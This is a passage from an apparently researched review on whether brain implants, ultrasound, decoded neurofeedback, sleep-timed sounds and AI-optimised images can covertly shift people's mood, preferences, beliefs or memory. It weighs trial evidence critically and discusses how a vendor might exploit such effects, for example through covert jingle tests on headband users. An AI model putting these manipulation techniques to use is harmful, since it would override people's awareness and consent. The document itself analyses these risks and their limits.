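A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) fitted the closest real counterpart to the invented depression implant in one 36-year-old woman whom antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped. The team first had to find which brain signal tracked her symptoms and where stimulation would relieve them (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021, *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*).

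Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in regions of a woman's brain involved in emotion. For ten days, the team recorded from them while she repeatedly rated her symptoms. They cut the recordings into 15-minute segments, labelled each by whether her symptoms were severe or mild, and trained a machine-learning model to tell the two apart. When she felt worse, a fast rhythm called gamma was stronger in her amygdala, and the model could classify her state correctly about 77% of the time from this signal alone. Over the same ten days, the team also tried stimulating different places. Stimulating one site in the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area connected to the brain's reward system, improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

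The surgeons then removed the temporary electrodes and implanted a NeuroPace device, which doctors normally use for epilepsy. One lead records from the amygdala and the other stimulates the second site. Whenever gamma activity crosses a threshold, the device delivers six seconds of current. It detected the signal 468 times a day on average, but the team capped stimulation at 300 bursts, or half an hour, a day so that evening treatment would not disturb her sleep. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days and below 10, the threshold for remission, several months later. Her score on a quicker daily scale fell from 12 to 1 by the morning after the team switched the device on.

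At one milliamp, the bursts worked without the patient feeling them. When the team doubled the current, she noticed it and on some trials felt worse. A stimulator can therefore change someone's mood hundreds of times a day without the person noticing any single intervention, and the invented case of the retuned implant depends on this. The patient in this study had agreed to such stimulation. The study had no sham period long enough to separate the device's effect from hope or chance, and the clinicians who rated her were usually, but not always, unaware of the settings. Scangos and colleagues say the study could not establish whether the treatment works in general.

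Earlier trials of ordinary, continuous DBS for depression give reason for caution. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise the two largest in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In one, with 29 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation of the ventral capsule and 14% to the sham. In the other, with 90 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate and 17% to the sham. Neither difference was statistically significant.

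A third trial is more encouraging, perhaps because its doctors took longer to find the right settings. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, reports that 10 of the trial's 25 patients improved substantially. Sixteen then received real and sham stimulation in separate periods, without knowing which was which. Their average depression score was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. The open phase alone could not have shown that the stimulation was responsible, since people often improve when doctors spend a year adjusting their treatment.

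UCSF is testing its personalised method in more patients. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the final stage of this trial, a blinded comparison of closed-loop stimulation with bursts on a fixed schedule and other conditions. The comparison would show whether the bursts need to respond to the brain signal or would work as well at any time. UCSF has also begun *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*, a feasibility study of the same approach in a second illness.

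On 24 November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University in China announced more striking results from its closed-loop implant, DeepAxtiv. All six patients who received it improved, and five went into remission, within one to eight weeks, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). The team has not published a paper. 邹 (2026), in *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破*, relays the team's comparison with an average response rate of 54% in studies of conventional DBS, but a trial with six patients and no control group cannot support that comparison. Zhang Hongjian, a device researcher in Shanghai whom 邹 interviewed, wants controlled studies at several hospitals and long follow-up. Miao (2026) writes in *Closed-loop neuromodulation* that closed-loop systems have demonstrably outperformed fixed ones, but the published trials do not yet show this for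 depression.

Devices that need no surgery have weaker effects, but researchers can test them on far more people. Jog, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for the Treatment of Depression*, gave 71 people with moderate to severe depression either a weak current through the scalp or a sham on 12 consecutive working days. Mood improved significantly more with the real current. In a 2024 trial, 174 people used Flow Neuroscience's headset at home for ten weeks. Scores on a 52-point depression scale fell by 9.4 points with real stimulation and 7.1 with the sham, so most of the improvement did not depend on the current.

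### Focused ultrasound

Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which is appealing because it can reach deep into the brain without surgery. Several beams, or one shaped beam, can be focused on a single deep point, whereas magnetic pulses and scalp currents mainly affect the brain's surface. At low intensity, ultrasound changes how neurons fire without destroying tissue.

Most of the mood and craving results so far lack a control group. *Deep transcranial ultrasound stimulation using personalized acoustic metamaterials improves treatment-resistant depression in humans* (Attali et al., 2025) reports on five people treated for five days with ultrasound aimed at the subcallosal cingulate. Their symptoms fell by 61% on average. *Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* (Rezai et al., 2025) reports on eight people with severe opioid addiction who received a single 20-minute session aimed at the nucleus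 accumbens, a small region central to reward. Ninety days later, their craving when shown drug-related pictures had dropped by about 90%. Participants in both studies knew they were getting the real treatment, and those in the second were also receiving standard addiction care.

In *Low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound amygdala neuromodulation*, Barksdale and colleagues (2025) applied real and sham ultrasound to the left amygdala of 29 patients with mood, anxiety or trauma-related disorders and 23 healthy people during brain scans. The real ultrasound reduced activity in the amygdala, and neither participants nor staff knew which type was being used. The patients then had 15 daily sessions without a sham comparison, after which their general distress had fallen by a moderate to large amount. The study therefore provides blinded evidence that ultrasound affects the brain, but its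 evidence for an effect on how people feel comes only from the unblinded sessions.

### Choices and preferences

Healthy volunteers' choices have also shifted after ultrasound. Yaakub and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, tested 26 adults three times each, after ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens, ultrasound aimed at another region, and a sham. The volunteers then played a game in which they had to learn which symbols usually led to a win. After stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, they learned differently from wins and were more inclined to repeat a choice that had just won. The ultrasound changed how strongly the game's rewards influenced their next choice, but it did not make them prefer any particular symbol.

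An experiment on macaques suggests that someone who controlled both the stimulation and the rewards could create a preference for an object of their choosing. Arsenault and colleagues (2014), in *Role of the Primate Ventral Tegmental Area in Reinforcement and Motivation*, let monkeys choose between two pictures and stimulated the ventral tegmental area, a source of the brain's dopamine, when the monkeys chose the one they liked less. The monkeys came to choose that picture more often, and when the researchers switched the stimulation to the other picture, the preference moved back. Merely showing a picture together with the stimulation also made the monkeys favour it later. The method required an electrode deep in the brain and repeated pairing.

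The best-known case of brain stimulation changing a person's taste was unintended. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione et al., 2014) describes a 59-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. Some months after his operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and began to listen to almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is a single case and nobody tested him blind, but the link to the battery makes coincidence less likely. His doctors would not have known how to make him prefer a different singer instead.

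### Memory

Stimulation can help people remember what they have just studied. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) tested 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. While the patients studied lists of words, the researchers recorded their brain activity and used it to train a model for each patient that predicted whether they would later recall a word. In later sessions, the model triggered a short burst of current whenever it predicted that the patient would not recall the word. Patients stimulated in the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, recalled about 15% more words, in relative terms, than from lists without stimulation. Stimulating other locations gave no benefit.

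The same research programme has since repeated the result. In a 2023 study led by Michael Kahana, eight epilepsy patients with a history of brain injury recalled 19% more with stimulation. In a 2024 study of 47 patients by Ezzyat's group, the benefit appeared when the electrode was close to white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. Confirmation by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. Stimulation can also impair memory. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, Jacobs and colleagues (2016) found worse recall in 49 patients when the current went to the structures most closely tied to forming memories.

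In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) tried to imitate the brain's own firing patterns instead of stimulating it nonspecifically. They recorded from two linked parts of the hippocampus in eight epilepsy patients and built a model that predicted firing in the second part from firing in the first. As a patient looked at an image to remember, the device stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted for successful storage. Performance improved by about 37% on a test after a short delay and by 35% on a later one.

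The team's follow-up in 2024 bears more directly on manipulation, because it tried to target the content of memory. For 14 patients, the researchers derived a fixed stimulation pattern for each of several image categories, such as animals or tools, and delivered it while the patient viewed pictures. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and in almost 40% among patients with poor memory who had stimulation on both sides of the brain. Some of the changes were for the worse. At most, the stimulation weakly influenced which kinds of picture someone remembered, and no pattern made anyone remember a picture they had never seen.

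### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Adaptive DBS is the only implanted closed-loop treatment discussed here that has moved from research into routine care for a movement disorder. It tracks beta, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second that in many patients grows stronger in the subthalamic nucleus when movement is slow and stiff. Medtronic's device measures beta through the same electrodes that deliver the current. In one mode, it raises the current gradually when beta is above an upper threshold and lowers it when beta is below a lower one. A second, faster mode uses one threshold and moves the current between two levels. A clinician sets the thresholds and current limits. Unlike the Tübingen algorithm, the device does not learn a new policy from rewards.

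The main evidence for adaptive deep brain stimulation is the ADAPT-PD trial, which Bronte-Stewart and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. Sixty-eight people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation tried the adaptive modes. The trial counted a mode as successful for a patient who kept roughly the same hours of good movement as before, without troublesome involuntary movements. The two-threshold mode succeeded for 91% of patients and the one-threshold mode for 79%. Patients were not randomly assigned to adaptive or continuous treatment, so the trial shows that adaptive stimulation is tolerable and about as good as continuous stimulation, but provides little evidence that it is better. The US approval of February 2025 rests largely on this trial.

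In a smaller experiment, reported in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn and colleagues (2024) personalised the signal and the algorithm for four patients, then switched them between adaptive and conventional stimulation at home without telling them which they were receiving. Adaptive stimulation halved the time they spent with their most bothersome symptom. Both studies aimed to improve movement, but the subthalamic nucleus is also connected to circuits for emotion and decision-making, which is why there is an argument about whether stimulating it changes personality.

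### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

In a Dutch case from 2004, brain stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the stimulator off, he was calm but bedridden. Doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it turned on and live in a psychiatric ward. For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease: a distressed mind in a repaired body?* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients whose movement had improved, and 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves.

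There is also experimental evidence for a narrower effect on decisions. Most people slow down when two options are almost equally good. In *Hold Your Horses*, Frank and colleagues (2007) tested Parkinson's patients with their stimulators on and off, and found that with the current on, they no longer slowed down for such choices and even answered faster. Stimulation seems to weaken a mechanism that normally gives people more time to make a hard choice. Someone in that state might be easier to sell to, but this is an inference, because the test used arbitrary symbols and no one was trying to influence the patients.

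Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, object that ethicists have built a large literature on very little data. They surveyed more than 1,500 articles on DBS and changes in personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or self. The number of theoretical papers had grown quickly, but few rested on first-hand studies of patients, and many relied on the same handful of case reports. Writers treat it as settled that DBS causes these changes, they say, when nobody has measured this properly. They still call such changes a serious ethical concern, and they do not conclude that patients are mistaken about their experiences.

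It is hard to tell whether stimulation causes changes in behaviour after surgery, because so much else changes too. Parkinson's disease itself alters mood and motivation. The dopamine drugs used to treat it can cause gambling and compulsive shopping, and doctors usually reduce them once stimulation works, which may leave a patient apathetic. Someone who regains mobility after years of dependence may also behave differently in ways that strain a marriage, even if stimulation has no direct effect on behaviour. The best test is the EARLYSTIM trial, which randomly assigned 251 patients to DBS with medication or medication alone. Lhommée and colleagues reported in 2018 that after two years, impulsive and other excessive behaviours had decreased in the DBS group and increased in the group on medication alone. On average, then, surgery made these behaviours less common in those patients, although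 an average can hide a few who became manic.

Other researchers think Gilbert and his co-authors went too far in doubting that deep brain stimulation changes personality. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept the demand for better evidence but argue that the concern should not be dismissed. One difficulty for the sceptical survey is that a psychiatrist can record a change relevant to personality, such as new irritability or recklessness, without using the word "personality". Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Personality Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation*, interviewed 16 Australian clinicians, who described irritability, impulsivity and poor decisions in some of their patients but disagreed about how much the stimulation itself contributed.

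The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. There is little good evidence that DBS directly alters personality in the sense of a lasting pattern of traits. But if personality also includes mood, restraint and energy while the current is on, some patients clearly change, and several cases reversed when doctors altered the settings. Changes of this second kind would be enough for manipulation, since a vendor could profit from a period of reduced restraint without altering anyone's lasting traits. However, none of these reports shows anyone steering such a change towards a chosen result.

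### How far stimulation reaches each target

| Target | Strongest results | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Current biased monkeys' motion judgements, distorted a patient's view of faces and let blind people make out letters | Needs electrodes in or on the brain; images are crude |
| Mood and motivation | Depression scores were lower with DBS on than off in a blinded crossover; one patient improved with bursts she could not feel | Two larger sham-controlled trials found no significant benefit |
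| Preferences | Monkeys came to favour a picture paired with stimulation; ultrasound made volunteers repeat rewarded choices | No controlled study shows a lasting, chosen preference in people |
| Beliefs | Magnetic pulses changed how people revised or rated beliefs | The pulses did not supply what to believe |

The entry for beliefs rests on two small TMS experiments. In *Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain*, Sharot and colleagues (2012) asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as burglary, then told them the true average. People normally revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. Pulses over the left inferior frontal gyrus removed this difference by making people take more account of bad news. In *Neuromodulation of group prejudice and religious belief*, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) reminded 38 volunteers of death, then had them rate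 religious statements. Those who had received real pulses over the posterior medial frontal cortex expressed about a third less belief than those who had received sham pulses. In both experiments, stimulation changed how people responded to what the experimenters told or asked them.

Nobody has used stimulation to implant a specific opinion or a fact about the outside world in a person. *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (Vetere et al., 2019) reports the nearest result, which is in mice. The researchers used light to activate the neurons that respond to a certain smell together with pathways that signal reward or punishment. The mice later approached or avoided the real smell, though they had never smelled it before. The method needs genetically modified neurons, and the association it created was far simpler than a belief that a drink is healthy or that a politician is honest.

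In one human case, stimulation did briefly cause something that fits the definition of a belief. While current was applied to his parietal cortex, one of Desmurget's patients lay still but said that he had moved his mouth and talked, and asked what he had said. This false belief was specific, but it concerned his own body and came from a false sensation of moving, and the people around him could have corrected it at once.

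## Can neurofeedback or sounds played during sleep change preferences without awareness?

In neurofeedback, a computer measures a person's brain activity and shows them a score, and they learn by trial and error to produce whatever activity raises it. The computer delivers no current or pulse to the brain. The trainer usually explains the goal, such as calming a particular region. Researchers at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute in Kyoto developed a version, decoded neurofeedback, in which people never learn what the score measures. In one small experiment, it changed how much people liked certain faces.

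### Decoded neurofeedback, step by step

Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, describe the procedure that five such studies shared. In the first session, the participant lies in a functional MRI scanner and does a simple task, such as rating faces. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and a decoder learns which pattern across the voxels goes with which response. In the study of faces, the decoder was a weighted sum:

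estimated liking = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where a₁ is the activity of the first voxel, w₁ is the weight the decoder gives it, and b is the person's average rating. The sum covered about 220 voxels.

Training starts on a later day. In each trial, the participant has six seconds to change their brain activity "somehow". The computer applies the decoder to the scan and, a few seconds later, shows a disc whose size depends on how closely the activity matched the target pattern. Participants earn more money for bigger discs, up to 3,000 yen a day on top of a fixed fee. They get no advice on what to think about, so they try doing mental arithmetic, recalling old memories or imagining the disc growing. Over hundreds of trials, the rewarded pattern becomes more common. The researchers then test whether the person's perception or feelings have changed.

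Unlike the software in the Tübingen experiment with magnetic pulses, which learned how to act on the volunteer, the decoder in decoded neurofeedback stays fixed. The volunteer learns instead, in return for a reward, but only the experimenter knows what the reward is for.

### From seeing to liking

The first experiment concerned vision. In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011) rewarded ten people for producing a the pattern of activity that stripes at one particular angle would evoke in the earliest visual areas of the cortex. Four people trained for five days and six for ten. They saw no stripes during training, only a disc that showed how closely their brain activity matched the pattern. Afterwards, they were better at recognising the trained angle in a very noisy image, but no better at recognising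 two other angles. Those who had produced the pattern more strongly during training improved more (a correlation of 0.87). Six people who only took the tests did not improve. None of the participants could say what the disc had measured. Even after learning that it tracked one of the three angles, they picked the right one no more often than chance.

In *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas* (Amano, Shibata and colleagues, 2016), 12 people looked at upright grey and black stripes over three days while the disc rewarded brain activity resembling the response to red. They came to see upright grey stripes as slightly reddish, while six untrained people did not, and the effect was still there three to five months later. None of the trained group reported having had red in mind. The training also unintentionally made horizontal stripes look slightly green. The researchers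 suspect that rewarding activity more like red than green shifted the balance between the neurons for the two colours.

The experiment on faces bears most directly on preferences. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016) had 30 people rate 400 faces from one to ten. For each person, they chose 15 faces with neutral ratings and showed one at the start of every training trial. The decoder estimated liking from the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of each hemisphere. The disc grew with the estimated liking for 12 people and with 11 minus that estimate for another 12, so the same instructions and payment scale rewarded the second group for the pattern for disliking.

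After three days of training, the first group liked the 15 faces more than before and the second group liked them less. Neither group changed its ratings of 15 other neutral faces that had not appeared in training, and six people who saw the faces without neurofeedback did not change their ratings either. Based on the published test statistics, the average rise works out to about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the average fall to about 1.0 times. These are large effects, but they measure how consistent the shift was, not how many points the ratings moved. The two groups earned similar bonuses, so money alone cannot explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions. Participants did no better than chance when guessing which group they had been in.

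Reversing a sum in the software therefore changed whether people came to like or dislike a face, and they could not tell which version they had received. They had volunteered, but a company that did this to its customers would be manipulating them under the definition used here. The result is limited as evidence of a changed preference. The final ratings came 20 minutes after the last session, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day, and participants only rated the faces and did not have to choose between them.

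### Fear changed in the body but not in what people reported

Building a decoder normally requires showing someone the target many times, according to the 2019 review *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*. That is unpleasant for a patient who fears spiders, and it would also reveal covert training. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, avoided this by using other people's scans. Thirty volunteers each viewed 3,600 pictures of animals and objects. The team used responses to the non-target pictures to align one person's brain patterns with those of the other 29, then translated the others' responses to the target into that person's pattern. Decoders built this way were right 82% of the time, compared with 72% for decoders trained on the person's own scans.

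Seventeen of the volunteers strongly feared at least two of the animals. A computer picked one animal as the target and another as the comparison, and neither the participants nor the staff were told which was which. After five sessions, the amygdala response and the skin's sweating response to pictures of the target animal had both fallen, with medium effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.55. Responses to the comparison animal did not change significantly. When participants had to say which of the two animals had been the target, 47% were right.

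The same researchers, with colleagues in Los Angeles, then tried the method on people with diagnosed phobias. In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024), Cushing, Lau and colleagues report that they planned to include 30 patients but could analyse only 18, because the pandemic disrupted recruitment until the funding ran out. The amygdala's response fell by 0.60 units for the target animal and 0.43 for the comparison animal, a significant difference. The skin measurements were unusable. Patients reported as much fear of the target animal as before, which the researchers had predicted from their earlier work. There was no follow-up visit.

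The results for fear make the results for faces harder to interpret. If training can reduce activity in the amygdala while people feel as frightened as before, a change in brain activity is poor evidence of a change in what someone feels or wants. The face experiment did find a change in what people reported, but none of the other studies described here repeated it.

### How far to trust these results

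Huang argued in 2016 that the learning in the first experiment should have been impossible. Its decoder used about 239 voxels per person. If activity in each voxel can go up or down, there are 2²³⁹ (roughly 10⁷²) possible patterns, too many for anyone to find the right one in a hundred or so trials. Huang also pointed out that many different states of the neurons could produce the same pattern in the scanner, so a successful score would not show which neurons had changed.

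In their *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"*, Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues answer that brain activity does not vary so freely. Ten underlying patterns accounted for about 60% of the variation in their recordings, and spontaneous activity resembled the responses to real stripes even before any learning. Participants therefore only had to repeat something their brains already did sometimes. This answers the argument from numbers well. They also argue that the learning itself proves the search was easy, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the result in dispute.

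If they are right, the method can reinforce a pattern that the brain already produces, such as mild liking, and attach it to a face, but there is no obvious way to use it to create a thought that the person has never had.

The checks on awareness are less conclusive than they look. Eight of the 17 participants (47%) answered correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 72%. A few participants could have had a partial idea of the target without affecting the result. The interviews also took place after training, by which time they may have forgotten a passing suspicion.

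Groups with ties to the Kyoto laboratory carried out all of these experiments. Mitsuo Kawato worked on every one and is the inventor on patents for the method. Cortese and colleagues note that only a few groups worldwide have had the chance to run such studies, and they released their data and software partly so that more groups could. We would learn more from an independent repeat of the face experiment, with more people and a follow-up test after a month, than from another experiment with a new target.

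### Timing sounds to slow brain waves

Sleep offers a different way to bypass awareness, because the sleeper does not have to do anything. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons in the cortex fall silent and become active again together roughly once a second, which appears on an EEG as a slow wave. A headband's software detects the low point of a wave, predicts the next rise and plays a brief burst of soft noise as it arrives. If the timing is right, the waves that follow tend to be larger.

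Slow waves help the brain store memories, so researchers hoped that larger waves would improve memory. Ngo and colleagues (2013) found that 11 people remembered more word pairs after a night of well-timed sounds than after a night without them. Later results were mixed. Henin and colleagues (2019) strengthened brain rhythms in the same way but found no benefit for memory.

Trials of consumer headbands have mostly measured sleep. Debellemaniere and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked for the manufacturer, studied 90 people who wore the Dreem headband at home. Slow-wave activity rose by about 44% in the four seconds after the first sound. Bressler and colleagues (2024) tested Elemind's headband, which times its sounds to a faster brain rhythm while the wearer is still awake. The 21 adults in the analysis normally took more than half an hour to fall asleep. With the sounds, they fell asleep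 about ten minutes sooner on average than in a comparison week when the headband stayed silent. Participants could have known which treatment they were getting because of that silence, and the researchers worked for the company. Neither trial tested whether the sounds changed people's preferences.

### Replaying a memory during sleep

Targeted memory reactivation uses sounds that already mean something to the sleeper. In the usual method, described in *Investigating the Formation and Consolidation of Incidentally Learned Trust*, people learn new information while hearing particular sounds, and researchers replay some of those sounds during deep sleep. The sounds are thought to prompt the brain to replay the memories attached to them, which makes those memories last. Hu and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis of 91 experiments found a small average benefit for memory (an effect size of 0.29).

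Some researchers want to use the technique to change attitudes. *Updating social evaluation during sleep*, a 2025 study, explains that people often react defensively when someone tries to change their attitudes, and that sleep might offer a way to do so that does not depend on conscious control. The research aims to reduce bias, but a manipulator would also want a way around someone's defences.

In the best-known attempt, Hu and colleagues (2015) measured gender and racial bias in 40 participants with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words and faces when the pairings fit a stereotype and when they contradict it. Participants then practised pairing women with science words and Black faces with positive words, and heard a different sound for each type of correct answer. The researchers played one of the two sounds while participants were in deep sleep during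 a 90-minute nap. Afterwards, only the bias linked to that sound had fallen. A week later, that bias was still below its level before the nap, but the difference between the two biases was no longer statistically significant.

Humiston and Wamsley (2019), in *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep*, repeated the experiment with the original materials. With 31 participants, they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. They played an average of 323 sounds per nap and found no effect. Bias linked to the replayed sound rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on the test's scale, while the other bias fell from 0.30 to 0.25, and neither change was significant. The range of plausible effects did not overlap with the range in the original study, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Combining both studies gives an effect of about 0.2, which they consider too small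 to matter much for any individual. They also excluded seven people who reported hearing the sound, even in a quiet laboratory.

The failure concerns one kind of attitude, so it does not show whether simpler preferences can be changed. Ai and colleagues (2018) played the spoken names of familiar snacks to people during a nap, and afterwards their preference for those snacks had increased relative to snacks whose names were not played. Playing the names to people who were awake did not have this effect. The experiment resembles the invented case of the headband that plays a drink's jingle, because advertising would already have linked the jingle to the drink while the wearer was awake. The study tested people soon after a single nap, and because it used foods they already valued, it does not show that a sleeper can acquire a new taste.

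Smells may have a stronger effect than sounds. Arzi and colleagues (2014) exposed sleeping smokers to the smell of cigarettes paired with the smell of rotten eggs or fish. Those exposed during a lighter stage of sleep reported smoking about a third less over the following week, and they did not remember the smells in the morning. The volunteers already wanted to quit, so the training did not work against their wishes.

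The stage of sleep matters in other experiments too. Hutchison, Pezzoli and colleagues (2021) found in *Targeted memory reactivation in REM but not SWS selectively reduces arousal responses* that replaying sounds during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, reduced emotional arousal, but replaying them during deep sleep did not. A device would have to identify the right stage for each purpose, and researchers do not yet know which stage works best for changing preferences.

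### Dream incubation and the 2021 protest

Dream incubation means prompting someone to dream about a chosen subject. Adam Haar Horowitz and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Dormio, a device worn on the hand that detects the start of sleep from muscle tone, heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance. It then plays a spoken prompt, wakes the user briefly to ask for a dream report, and lets them fall asleep again. In an experiment published in 2020, the prompt was to think of a tree, and about two-thirds of the dream reports mentioned one. The volunteers heard the prompt while still partly awake and knew its purpose, so the experiment shows that people can steer their own dreams with help. The researchers did not test whether someone can steer another person's dreams secretly, or whether dreaming about a tree makes anyone like trees more.

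In early 2021 the brewer Molson Coors, which could not advertise nationally during the Super Bowl, invited people to watch a short film before bed and play a soundscape overnight so that they would dream about its beer. Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist who advised the company, said that five of the 18 people in a trial reported dreaming of its drinks. The trial had no comparison group, and people who had just watched a beer advertisement several times might have dreamed of beer without the soundscape.

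About 40 sleep and dream researchers signed an open letter protesting the beer campaign. Haar Horowitz wrote it with Robert Stickgold, his collaborator on Dormio, and Antonio Zadra. They accepted that the campaign was open and voluntary, but objected to where it might lead. Many people sleep next to a smart speaker, which could play sounds to someone who had never agreed to hear them and would not remember them. They called for regulation before such advertising became established. They based their argument on the experiments with sleeping smokers and similar studies, not on evidence that the campaign increased sales.

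### What covert use outside a laboratory would require

The main obstacle to using decoded neurofeedback covertly is equipment. Every experiment needed a hospital-grade scanner, and Cortese and colleagues explain that even small head movements can spoil the decoder's score. A consumer EEG headset cannot resolve the fine patterns these decoders use. EEG neurofeedback also has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. Schönenberg and colleagues (2017) found that real and sham training worked equally well in adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Covert use would need a portable sensor that could detect the relevant pattern, or evidence that a cruder signal was enough.

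The training time is less of an obstacle. In the face experiment, each participant trained for about an hour a day for three days, plus about 50 minutes of scanning to build the decoder. Plenty of people spend longer than that on a new game. A game might also get people to cooperate. Participants have to try to raise the score, but they don't have to know what it measures, and players already work for points without asking how the software calculates them. The European Commission has described a hypothetical game that secretly trains its players' brains in this way.

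Sleep devices have the opposite problem. The hardware is already on sale, but it has no reliable effect on preferences. The wearer only has to fall asleep, and a headband could play thousands of sounds a month. To be useful for manipulation, a sound would have to change a preference, leave the sleeper asleep, and still affect what the person buys days later. The snack result suggests that a sound may be able to change preferences for products people already like, but no experiment has met all three requirements together.

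The more people a device reaches, the smaller the effect a manipulator would need. An effect of 0.2 would hardly be noticeable in one person, and nobody could use it to make a particular wearer buy a particular drink. But a vendor with a million headbands would need only a small rise in average sales. It could test the jingle by playing it to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two groups bought, in a far larger experiment than any sleep laboratory has run.

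## Can AI-designed images and virtual reality change perception and memory?

An AI system can act on someone's brain through images, without electrodes or a sleeping user, because everything a person sees changes the brain's activity. Researchers have used AI models to design pictures that strongly activate chosen neurons, make people name the wrong animal, or lead them to misremember a photograph. Virtual reality can also alter the space around a user without the user noticing. Most experiments tested people only during or soon after viewing, so there is little evidence about lasting effects on beliefs.

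### Running a vision model backwards

A vision model normally takes a picture and produces a label such as "dog". Its layers of simple units respond to edges, then textures, then parts of objects. Their activity resembles activity in successive areas of the visual cortex closely enough for researchers to predict one from the other. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, ran film clips through a network that could already recognise objects. They then found the weighted sum of its units' activity that best matched the functional MRI responses of people who had watched the same clips. The result was a function, r(x), that predicts the response of one patch of cortex to any picture x.

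To run the model backwards, the software starts with a picture of random noise. It calculates, for every pixel, how much the predicted response would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Then it adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats:

new picture = old picture + η × ∇r(old picture),

where ∇r is the list of pixel-by-pixel effects and η (eta) sets the size of each step. After 2,500 rounds, the noise has become a picture. If the target is a region that responds to faces, the picture contains eyes and mouths, although nobody told the software to draw them.

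The same method can alter an existing photograph. The software starts from the photograph instead of noise and keeps the total change below a fixed limit, called a budget. A small budget keeps the result close to the original.

### Driving neurons and brain regions

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tested this approach on monkeys in 2019. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they matched 5 to 40 neurons at a time in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, to units in a model. They then computed images meant to activate particular neurons. These images made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. For most of the neurons tested, the team could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbours'. The images did not resemble natural objects, and the model predicted responses to them with about 54% accuracy, compared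 with nearly 90% for natural images.

DiCarlo's group has since hidden the same kind of signal in ordinary photographs. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a model to those responses and used it to compute small changes to new photographs, which they showed the next day. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, although the changes were nearly invisible. Across many targets, the altered photographs shifted a site's activity by an average of about two-thirds of its normal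 range, with smaller side effects on the other sites.

The researchers speculate that augmented-reality glasses could one day deliver such changes, but this would be hard to do. Their model predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture, so the glasses would have to compute a new change for each view. In the experiment, computing each change typically took 5,000 steps. The pictures entered through the eyes, but fitting the model had required electrodes in the same animal's brain. The team did not test whether the monkeys perceived anything differently.

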